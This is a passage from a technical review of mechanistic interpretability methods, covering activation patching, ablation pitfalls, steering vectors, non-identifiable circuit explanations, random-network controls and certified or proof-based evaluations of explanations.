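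Wu and colleagues also object to calling any of this an illusion, because they think the patches reveal real facts about what the network can do. For example, the copying network could be described as computing x − x + x, which contains two ways of copying x. A network's natural activations can also vary along directions that later components ignore, and there is no reason to expect a genuine distributed representation to exclude those directions.

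Both sides can accept the measurements, which support different claims. The patch shows that the layer 8 MLP could pass on the position of a name if its activations took certain values. The first row of the table is strong evidence that the MLP doesn't do this on ordinary inputs, which is what matters for identifying the network's algorithm. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, where an earlier signal can't bypass an edit, and then checking how the direction produces its effect. They confirmed that the four known heads write to the direction they found in the stream.

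### States the network never reaches

The copying network can never produce the patched activation (3, 2, 1), because its second neuron is 0 on every input. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues ask how often interventions produce such activations and when this matters.

Partial patches can easily produce activations outside the range the network normally produces. Suppose a network's activations fill a disc of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the center. Grant and colleagues prove that boxes aligned with the coordinates are the only convex shapes for which every such swap gives a point inside the shape. The problem is worse for a ring of months or numbers, since most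 mixtures of two of its points lie off the ring.

Grant and colleagues also tested whether three common methods move language models' activations away from natural ones: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping variables with a version of distributed alignment search. They used earth mover's distance, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. For all three methods, the edited activations were farther from natural ones than comparable natural activations were from each other. The researchers stress that this doesn't invalidate the studies that used these methods.

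Some divergence from natural activations is harmless. If an edit adds v to an activation h, and later weights W satisfy Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the edit cannot affect anything computed from Wh. Similarly, if a later layer's output depends only on whether a number is positive, replacing 8 with 3 doesn't change that output, even if the patch creates a combination of values that never occurs naturally. Whether the divergence matters depends on the claim, because an edit with no effect on the final answer could still mislead someone about the steps in between.

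Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how divergence can do harm. The network sorts inputs into two classes, A and B, each containing two kinds of input. Its three hidden neurons feed a score, and the network assigns an input to class A if the score is above zero. They made a steering vector in a standard way, by subtracting the average activation for B from the average for A, and added it to the activations for each B input.

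| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after steering | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after steering | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering moves every B input into class A, but for the first kind of B, the whole effect comes from neuron 3, which no natural input activates. Steering's success on those inputs therefore provides no evidence about how the network recognizes A.

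The same hidden change can cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a number supplied by the context. After steering, the first kind of B counts as A when the number is below 0.75 and as C when it is higher, whereas natural inputs would not count as C until the number passed 1.25. A researcher who tested only numbers below 0.75 would conclude that the steering worked without side effects.

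One proposed safeguard is to move each edited activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. In the example, this switches off neuron 3, and steering no longer works. Grant and colleagues conclude that the effect came from the unnatural state. But the nearest mixture is the exact average of the two kinds of A, and the network also scores that average at 0, so an average of two natural activations is not necessarily natural for the network.

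Their main proposal is to change how researchers train the map used for swaps. Suppose a swap should leave the network with certain values of the algorithm's variables. The researcher finds natural activations that have those values, averages them to get a target h_target, and penalizes the distance between the target and the edited activation h*:

penalty = ½‖h* − h_target‖² − ½ cos(h*, h_target)

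Grant and colleagues added this penalty to the price-comparison experiment on Alpaca. With a small weight on the penalty, the edited activations moved closer to natural ones while interchange-intervention accuracy stayed about the same. In an artificial task with ten classes, they trained one map on behavior alone and another on a version of the penalty alone. Both maps achieved over 99% accuracy, but the earth mover's distance was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second. When they trained maps on one group of classes and tested them on another, maps that produced less divergence in training tended to be more accurate, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy.

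This is evidence that two maps with nearly perfect scores can differ in how well they generalize. But Grant and colleagues acknowledge that, even with the penalty, a small divergence can activate a hidden path, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless. The averaging may also cause problems for curved representations. If the activations averaged into a target are spread around a ring, their average lies near the center, where the network's own activations may never fall.

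In a real model, the simplest precaution is to compare the edit with the range of values the model normally uses, as Che and Li did for Gemma's unknown-name feature.

### When ablation gives the wrong size of effect

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if another component compensates for its loss. Suppose component A adds 6 to the score of the right answer. Component B, in a later layer, adds 6 minus whatever A has contributed, so it normally adds nothing. Removing A leaves the score at 6 because B then adds 6. Removing B also leaves it at 6. A researcher who ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although removing both reduces the score to 0.

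Researchers call this self-repair, or the hydra effect. It differs from redundancy, in which the network holds several copies of the information before the ablation, as Jiang's small networks did.

Language models may also have several ways to recall a fact. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, switched off neurons and found that they usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. If several such neurons support an answer, the model may still give it when any one of them is switched off. A small effect from ablating one neuron is therefore weak evidence that the neuron plays no part in recalling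 the fact.

One remedy is to ablate the suspected components together. Another is to remove the earlier component while holding later ones at their normal outputs. In the example, removing A while fixing B at 0 would reduce the score from 6 to 0, which shows how much A normally adds directly. But this creates an unnatural state, since B would never output 0 when A was missing. Ordinary ablation tests whether the network can do without A, so researchers need both measurements to distinguish a component that does nothing from one that has a substitute.

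The opposite error occurs when ablation damages something other than the function under study. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(s + c − 4), where s is a useful signal and c is an input from another component that always equals 4. The neuron outputs s whenever s is positive. Setting c to zero makes the output zero for any s up to 4, so the component seems essential to the signal, even though c carries no information about s. Replacing c with its average value of 4 would leave the output unchanged.

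Average values don't help with every case. Grant and colleagues describe a layer that computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

where h₁ and h₂ are equal on every natural input and cancel out. For (3, 3, −1, −1), y is −1. Removing h₂ alone makes it 2, which reverses any decision based on the sign of y, while removing h₁ and h₂ together leaves it at −1. They think exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in real networks.

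A large edit can also make a direction seem more important than it is. When Khan and colleagues removed emotion directions completely, accuracy fell sharply. When they scaled the removal down to match the size of a random removal, accuracy fell only slightly more than it did with the random one. Some of the sharp fall may therefore have been general damage. We can't say how much, because the smaller edit also removed less of the emotion information.

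Steering can also change behaviors other than the one it targets. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark that measures these side effects, reports them in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a November 2024 review, recommends testing a steered model on short versions of standard benchmarks and measuring how well it predicts ordinary high-quality text. The same checks would be useful after an ablation. If removing a supposed addition circuit also makes the model worse at unrelated writing, the drop in the model's addition score is weaker evidence that the circuit is specific to addition.

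### One vector, four tasks

An intervention can have a strong and reliable effect without showing what a direction represents. Suppose adding a vector to a model's activations makes it write negative reviews. The natural interpretation is that the vector represents negative sentiment. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that directions in a network's activations correspond to concepts, adding more of the vector should then strengthen the sentiment, and adding a second vector should add a second concept.

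*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) reports two experiments on commonly used language models that contradict these expectations. In the first, Hewitt trained a single vector d and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding d scaled by each strength steered the model toward a different task, and not toward the other three. One task was to respond with negative sentiment, as judged by another language model, to requests such as one for a few sentences about a weekly trip to a shop.

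In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. Their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task rather than a combination of the first two.

Ordinary neurons can produce both effects. For the first, let α be the steering strength. Then ReLU(α − 1) − 2ReLU(α − 2) + ReLU(α − 3) is 1 when α is 2, and 0 when α is below 1 or above 3. Several combinations like this, centered on different strengths, could each trigger a different task. For the second, let x and y be the amounts of the two vectors, and suppose three later neurons control three tasks.

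| Vectors added | ReLU(x − y) | ReLU(y − x) | ReLU(x + y − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| first only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| second only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

These calculations show only that such behavior doesn't require an unusual mechanism. The models Hewitt studied may produce it in another way, perhaps by activating paths they don't use on ordinary text.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are unnatural, because he trained them by gradient descent to have these effects. A researcher who subtracts one average activation from another might never find anything similar. Hewitt rejects this objection, arguing that averages of activations in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too, and that trained vectors steer better and damage the text's quality less. He invites critics to define "natural" in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that this may be possible.

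Hewitt's results show that a direction can steer successfully without representing a single concept, but not how often this happens with directions found by other methods. He grants that some directions may work as the linear hypothesis predicts. His challenge is most serious for directions found by optimization, including those from distributed alignment search, because a search that rewards only the desired output at one steering strength does not favor directions that keep the same meaning at every strength.

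The meaning of less contrived vectors can also be ambiguous. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways to extract steering vectors for risk-taking in four open language models. They applied each vector at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire about itself and while it performed a task involving risk. Largely separate directions controlled what the models reported and what they did. A researcher who tested a vector only on the questionnaire might call it a "risk-taking direction", even though it had little influence on the risks the model took.

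### Controls for interventions

A random direction is a useful comparison only if it matches the tested direction in any property that could produce an effect by itself. For steering, the two vectors should have the same length. For ablation, the two edits should remove similar amounts of variation, which was not true of the random controls used for the grid of words. When researchers have trained a direction, a random one is too weak a comparison, so they should also run the same search where there is nothing to find, as Makelov and colleagues did with an MLP of random weights.

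A researcher can test whether the method for finding a direction depends on the concept by shuffling the labels. They assign the labels at random, compute a new direction from the same activations, scale it up to the original vector's length, and repeat the intervention. The scaling is needed because the averages of two shuffled groups are usually close together, so the vector between them is short. If the new direction works as well as the original, the effect doesn't depend on the labeled distinction.

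Testing several strengths would reveal the problem with Hewitt's first vector, provided the researcher measured more than one kind of output. A score for negative sentiment alone would only show a rise at one strength and a fall at the others. Researchers should include strengths from the natural range and try the edits on varied prompts, since Grant and colleagues' example gave different results in different contexts. Detecting the failure in Hewitt's second experiment would require testing vectors in combination.

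A prediction of the exact output is harder to satisfy by accident than a prediction that the output will change. In the base-digit task, the prediction was that a network given a quotient computed in base 10 would answer 09. An edit that produced wrong digits at random would match this prediction about one time in 15, because base 16 has 15 wrong digits for each right one. General damage could therefore lower accuracy a great deal without often producing the predicted mistake.

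But the patches on factual recall produced the intended answers, even though they worked through a path that the MLP did not normally use. To detect such a path, researchers must also predict what happens inside the network. In the task with Mary and John, patching an entire component that carries the position signal should affect the answer, and the heads in layers 9 to 11 should shift their attention from one name to the other.

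## Do causal tests single out one algorithm?

Even if researchers avoid these problems and a network responds to every swap as their proposed algorithm predicts, another algorithm might predict the same responses. Statisticians call a model's parameters non-identifiable when the data can't determine their values. In the model y = abx, for example, measurements of x and y can reveal the product ab but not a and b separately. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the accepted tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* notes that well-known papers speak of discovering "the circuit" for a behavior, as though there could only be one, and tests this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively.

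### Every explanation of a tiny network

The study's main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers trained it on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that still gave every correct answer with the rest deleted, and found 85. They then tried to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, by choosing a threshold and counting activations above it as 1 and below it as 0. The circuits had 45,543 consistent descriptions in total, an average of 535.8 each.

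They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to search for neurons that hold the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms achieved perfect accuracy, with a total of 159 different placements of their variables.

A second XOR network of the same size shows how two explanations can conflict. One of its circuits uses two neurons in the first hidden layer. The table gives the ranges that the study's thresholds imply for one of these neurons.

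| Inputs | Activation | Gate if the threshold is −0.003 | Gate if the threshold is 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaning of the gate | | "not both" | "neither" |

In one explanation, this neuron computes "not both" and its partner computes "neither". The network outputs 1 when "not both" is true and "neither" is false. The other explanation swaps the two neurons' roles. The partner's activations fall into three ranges in the same order, so both explanations fit every activation and every output. Of the 24 explanations the study lists for this circuit, twelve assign the roles one way and twelve the other.

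A swap could show whether the first neuron computes "not both" or "neither". For the input (0, 0), the answer is 0. Suppose we copy in the neuron's activation from (0, 1). If the neuron computes "not both", its value is 1 in both runs, so the answer should stay at 0. If it computes "neither", its value falls from 1 to 0, so the answer should change to 1. Many of the circuit explanations may therefore pass only because this part of the study involves no swaps. The restriction to two-valued gates also inflates the number of explanations. This neuron's activation falls as the number of 1s rises, so a researcher who allowed three values could call it a count of the 1s.

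Far fewer formulas passed the interchange interventions in the second network. The researchers listed 56 formulas for XOR, and only four passed. All four check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Two differ only in which value counts as true, and the other two check for "at least one" twice. But the tests didn't show where the network does this, since either of two neurons could represent "at least one". This would matter to anyone planning to edit the network, though perhaps not to someone who only wants to know the algorithm.

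As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements that passed the swap tests rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one passing placement. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced these numbers, up to about four gates. Language models perform far more tasks than these networks but also have far more neurons, so it is hard to say whether they would have more or fewer explanations. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

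### A map that can match any algorithm

The XOR study matched variables to neurons, while distributed alignment search matches them to coordinates after a rotation. Causal abstraction also permits maps that bend and scramble the space, as long as they are reversible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any such map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

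- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct answers.

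These conditions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if its arithmetic is exact.

The network that adds three whole numbers can show why the theorem holds. There are more real numbers than possible inputs, because only the inputs can be put in a list. We can therefore encode each activation so that every coordinate identifies the whole input. The coordinate that supposedly holds x + y then also determines x, y and z.

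Swapping that coordinate from the source (4, 5, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3) mixes two codes. No input has the resulting code, so whoever builds the map can choose which activation it stands for. An algorithm that starts with x + y predicts an output of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, while one that starts with y + z predicts 1 + 5 + 9 = 15. The builder can support either algorithm by picking an activation that makes the network give the predicted answer. An unused activation with the right effect is always available, because if an activation clearly favors one answer, those close enough to it give the same answer. Repeating this for every possible swap gives either algorithm a perfect score.

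Nearly all of the match between the network and the algorithm comes from the map, which has to contain the right response to every swap, like a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues describe this as a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem proves that the map exists, but not that training on a limited number of examples could find it.

They therefore trained some maps, using reversible neural networks as the flexible kind. The task was again to name the recipient in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm has a single variable for the order in which the names appear. The models were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored nearly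 perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only once the model had finished training.

The theorem doesn't cover the random models, because they can't do the task. The experiment shows that a high score is possible even when the network has no working algorithm.

In practice, flexible maps did not fit every algorithm. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, they scored over 80% with random networks, where guessing would score 50%. But an algorithm that only stores the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even in trained networks. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for that algorithm, because the networks' activations seem to identify the first object.

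### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In 1988, Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a finite number of states by fixed rules. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through physical states s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. If we define A as "s₁ or s₃" and B as "s₂ or s₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just like an automaton that alternates between those two states.

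David Chalmers replied in 1996 that this pairing covers only what the rock happened to do. A system that implements an automaton must also make the right transitions from states it was not in and with inputs it did not receive. Because someone could meet this demand for simple automata with little more than a clock and a dial, Chalmers also required the automaton's state to have several components, each matched to a separate part of the physical system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* presents its own account as a more precise version of this idea.

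The demand for counterfactuals does not rule out the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof, which pass every possible interchange intervention.

The demand for separate parts is more useful. The coordinates in the proof aren't really separate, because each one can depend on every neuron in the layer, and the whole input can be recovered from any one of them. The proof would fail if researchers had to choose the parts, such as groups of neurons, before considering any algorithm. But that rule would also exclude the small network that rotates p and q by 20° before computing "p and q", even though most researchers would want to say that it represents p and q. Chalmers's reply therefore applies to neural networks only if we can say which coordinates count as genuine parts, which means deciding which maps to allow.

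Separate parts can stop a network from matching every algorithm, but the network may still match more than one. The XOR study used whole neurons as the parts, and several explanations still passed its swap tests.

### Which maps should researchers allow?

One argument for the usual restriction to linear maps is that a layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so later parts of a network can easily use information that a linear map recovers. If it takes an eight-layer map to recover a variable, the map may be doing calculations that the network never does.

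The best evidence for the restriction comes from an experiment by Sutter and colleagues where they knew which algorithm each network used. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the second pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm checks whether pairs one and two both match and whether pairs two and three both match, and answers "true" if either check succeeds. The other checks whether pair one or pair three matches, and answers "true" if pair two matches as well. The two algorithms always give the same answer. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second, then used linear maps to test each network for both.

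| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Swap accuracy for the first algorithm | Swap accuracy for the second algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 1.00 | about 0.75 |
| Second | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times. With flexible maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both networks, and the difference largely disappeared.

However, training had stored the variables in fixed groups of neurons, which is ideal for a linear map. The experiment shows that linear maps can distinguish algorithms when a network represents their variables linearly, but not how often networks do so without being trained to. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence, that instead represent each symbol by a vector's direction and its place in the sequence by the vector's size.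 If a symbol occurs twice, their vectors lie along the same line, so no rotation can give each position its own coordinates.

The same paper reported in 2025 that nobody had found a variable of this kind in a pretrained language model. A circle of months is not an example, because it lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate the plane. The lack of examples is weak evidence that there are none, because most searches have used linear methods, which would miss nonlinear variables. Sutter and colleagues lean toward linear maps for the Pythia models because the scores from linear maps followed the models' real performance more closely, but they concede that they cannot justify this preference formally.

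Researchers can also require a map to work on new inputs. The experiment with Mary and John used different sentences for training and testing, but many of the same names appeared in both. Sutter and colleagues repeated it for the largest model with no names in common. Flexible maps failed on the random model but still scored perfectly on the trained model, where linear maps scored reasonably well. The earlier maps for the random model had apparently memorized facts about particular names.

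This test takes little compute and exposes maps that work as lookup tables, so there is little reason to omit it. But it does not single out one algorithm. In the experiment with three pairs of objects, flexible maps matched both algorithms even though the test inputs were new random vectors. New inputs are most informative when they differ from the training inputs in a way that the algorithm should ignore, as the new names did.

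### Does simplicity help?

If two algorithms predict every test result equally well, any preference between them must come from their prior probabilities. A common view is that simpler explanations should have higher prior probabilities.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* doubts that choosing simpler circuits will single out one explanation. In its experiments, preferring the circuits with the fewest parts still left more than one. The paper also questions why one extra neuron should rule out a completely different explanation. Training doesn't necessarily produce the simplest circuit, so a network may use a larger one.

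Simplicity seems more useful for judging maps. In the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, but one or two layers were enough only late in training. A researcher could compare algorithms by how complicated a map each one needs to reach a given accuracy. This measure would penalize an algorithm that needs a lookup table, but not necessarily one that needs a short nonlinear map.

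It is hard to decide how much accuracy should outweigh how much complexity. Sutter and colleagues recall that researchers had the same argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself. Those researchers proposed several ways to measure the trade-off but never agreed on one.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Another response is to accept that several explanations can be valid. Physicists do this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but predict the same observations. This is reasonable when no further experiment could separate the explanations. But the two explanations of the XOR circuit predict different results for a single swap, so it was too early to accept both.

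Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose asking instead whether two networks share an algorithm, whatever it is. If a small model and a large one do, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one.

They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To allow for approximate matches, they measure the distance between the two sets of networks. Let I₁ and I₂ be the sets of networks that implement interpretations A₁ and A₂. Then

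distance(A₁, A₂) = the larger of max d(F, I₂) over F in I₁ and max d(G, I₁) over G in I₂

where d(F, I₂) is the distance from network F to the nearest member of I₂. The interpretations are approximately equivalent if this distance is below a chosen limit. A single network that fits both interpretations is not enough, because the whole sets have to be close.

Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer. They make variants of each model by altering components that play no part in the behavior. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model, measuring similarity by how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. Each round makes this comparison once for each model. If s is the number of times in n rounds that a model is closer to its own variant,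 the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If two models use different algorithms, each should always be closer to its own variant, so s/n is 2 and congruity is 0. If they use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both 1.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that count, turned each into a transformer, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it reflected how closely the methods were related.

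They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task with Mary and John. Earlier research had found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between them.

These results are encouraging, but neither experiment shows that the score tracks the algorithm rather than something correlated with it. All 100 variants of a program descend from the same transformer, which may be why their activations are similar. Sun and Toneva did not test two independently written transformers that run the same program. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, which could make their activations different even if they used the same algorithm. In a third experiment, GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its method for naming parts of speech, a middling score that is hard to interpret.

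Sun and Toneva also prove bounds that connect activations to algorithms. Roughly, if two models give similar answers but have very different activations, their interpretations must differ by at least a certain amount. Similar activations limit how much the interpretations can differ, but this limit is useful only if the interpretations are specific. An interpretation as vague as "gives the right answer" fits networks that have little in common, so similar activations would guarantee almost nothing about it. The Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms, for example, though both start from numbers on circles.

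This approach has the earlier problems too. To make variants, researchers must know which components a model uses for the task, and the XOR study found many candidate circuits. The set of networks that implement an interpretation also depends on which maps researchers allow. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that if any map is allowed, any circuit that gives the right outputs would implement a sufficiently vague interpretation.

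Sutter and colleagues' networks for comparing three pairs of objects would be a harder test of congruity. They are the same size and do the same task, but run different algorithms by design. Researchers could train several networks for each algorithm from different random starting points. If congruity measures what Sun and Toneva intend, it should be high between separately trained networks that use the same algorithm and low between those that use different ones.

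## How much proof does a mechanistic claim need?

More than one algorithm can pass the same tests, so researchers must decide when the evidence for one of them is strong enough to rely on. They disagree, partly because they want explanations for different purposes. Some mainly want to rule out results that an untrained network would also give. Others want a mathematical guarantee, and still others will accept any explanation that helps them improve or check a model.

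### Comparisons with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis, they found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were likely to look significant by chance.

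*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. Its first demonstration uses an untrained version of BERT with random weights. Some of the network's principal components still correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

The correlations are easier to deal with. If a researcher runs 200 tests and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, about ten will pass by chance, and a standard correction for multiple testing removes most of them. The probe, however, really does beat chance, because random weights scramble the input without destroying all of its information, as in the base-digit networks. Its success therefore doesn't show that training taught the network anything about sentiment.

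The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on many random networks of the same design. If B is the number of random networks,

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network and 0.31 if 30 do. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none matches. The same calculation works for interventions, with random directions in place of random networks. A study that compares its direction with a single random one can't get a p-value below 0.5, however large the difference is.

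The paper applied the test to three common uses of probes. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The third use was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations. A probe on the embeddings alone reached an R² of about 0.45. When all the layers above the embeddings were randomized, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer, whereas with the trained layers it rose slightly. The later layers add something to the model's representation of location, but most of what the probe finds is already in the embeddings.

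These results count against the claim that training made information about sentiment easier to read from BERT, but they don't show that BERT lacks that information. The choice of random network also determines what the test can show. In the Pythia test, the embeddings kept their trained values, so the test measured only what the later layers contribute. Other controls include randomizing one block of layers, shuffling the labels and using a partly trained version of the network.

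### A geometry that random data also produces

Sometimes the method of analysis creates the shape. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al., 2025; not the study on grids of words) represents a category such as "animal" as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. In this geometry, the vector for a broad category is perpendicular to the step from that category to a narrower one, such as from "animal" to "mammal".

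In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with categories of completely unrelated objects and found the same polytopes and right angles. They found both again after replacing the model's output vectors for tokens with random ones. "Joy" also came out roughly perpendicular to "sadness", although one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

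The explanation is that the original method first "whitens" the token vectors, rescaling the space so that they vary equally in every direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this makes almost all of them nearly perpendicular. A slightly adapted version of Golechha and colleagues' example shows why the rest follows. Suppose six tokens have perpendicular vectors of length one, and we put the first three in a meaningless category, represented by their average:

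- category: (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0)
- step from the category to the first token: (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0)

The dot product is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two vectors are perpendicular whatever the tokens mean. Gemma-2B, one of the models in the original study, has far more tokens than dimensions, so its token vectors can't all be exactly perpendicular. But with 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically only about 0.02 away from zero.

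The model may still organize concepts in hierarchies, but the right angles are very weak evidence of it because they would appear either way. Some newer work on geometry includes controls for this. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026), for example, shuffles the category labels, runs the same prompts through an untrained network, and repeats its visualizations with three projection methods.

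### How certain is a score?

A trained network can easily beat random ones while its exact score remains uncertain. Suppose 95% of the interchange interventions in a sample give the predicted output. The true rate over all possible swaps could be higher or lower. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the number of runs n that is enough to estimate the rate to within ±ε, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong:

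n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, an estimate within 0.05 needs 738 runs, and one within 0.01 needs 18,445.

This guarantee holds only if the researcher chooses n in advance. Researchers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when the score seems good enough, which favors lucky streaks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with intervals that have a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the experiment, so a researcher can check as often as they like and stop at any time. One version also narrows its intervals faster when the results vary little.

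Asiaee tested it on the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to choose between two names. Copying the normal activations of 13 of these heads into runs on corrupted prompts restored about 97% of the model's preference for the right name. The faster method needed 102 runs to certify that at least 90% was restored, while the simpler one needed 1,875. But copying just three of the heads was enough to get the same certificate after 110 runs. Both certificates can be correct, so a certificate doesn't show which heads make up the circuit.

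A certificate also applies only to the kind of intervention the researcher sampled. Asiaee compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with a compressed version of it by swapping coordinates between runs. The two gave the same answer 98.4% of the time when each coordinate had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Calling the compressed version "98% faithful" would be misleading without a description of the swaps.

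Asiaee acknowledges that the method deals with estimation, not identification. It can establish how often an explanation passes a test, but not whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure. The method could have given an excellent certificate to Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps, which scored perfectly on random models.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a different standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high bound with little computation.

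Each of 151 small transformers was trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head. On average, the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. It copies the numbers it attends to, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

One way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible sequences, about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works.

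A shorter proof relies on attention producing a weighted average. If the model is right whenever a sequence contains only the largest number, the last number and one other, it will also be right when several others appear together. For the sequence (10, 25, 60, 3), the proof only has to check sequences made from 60, 3 and 10, and from 60, 3 and 25. There are at most 64³ such combinations, about 262,000, and the proof can reuse many intermediate results.

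The shortest proofs use the rest of the explanation, which is that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. This means a proof can group all the numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case for them.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about the model's internals | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
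| the separate paths through the model | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| the full explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| the full explanation, without one refinement | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |

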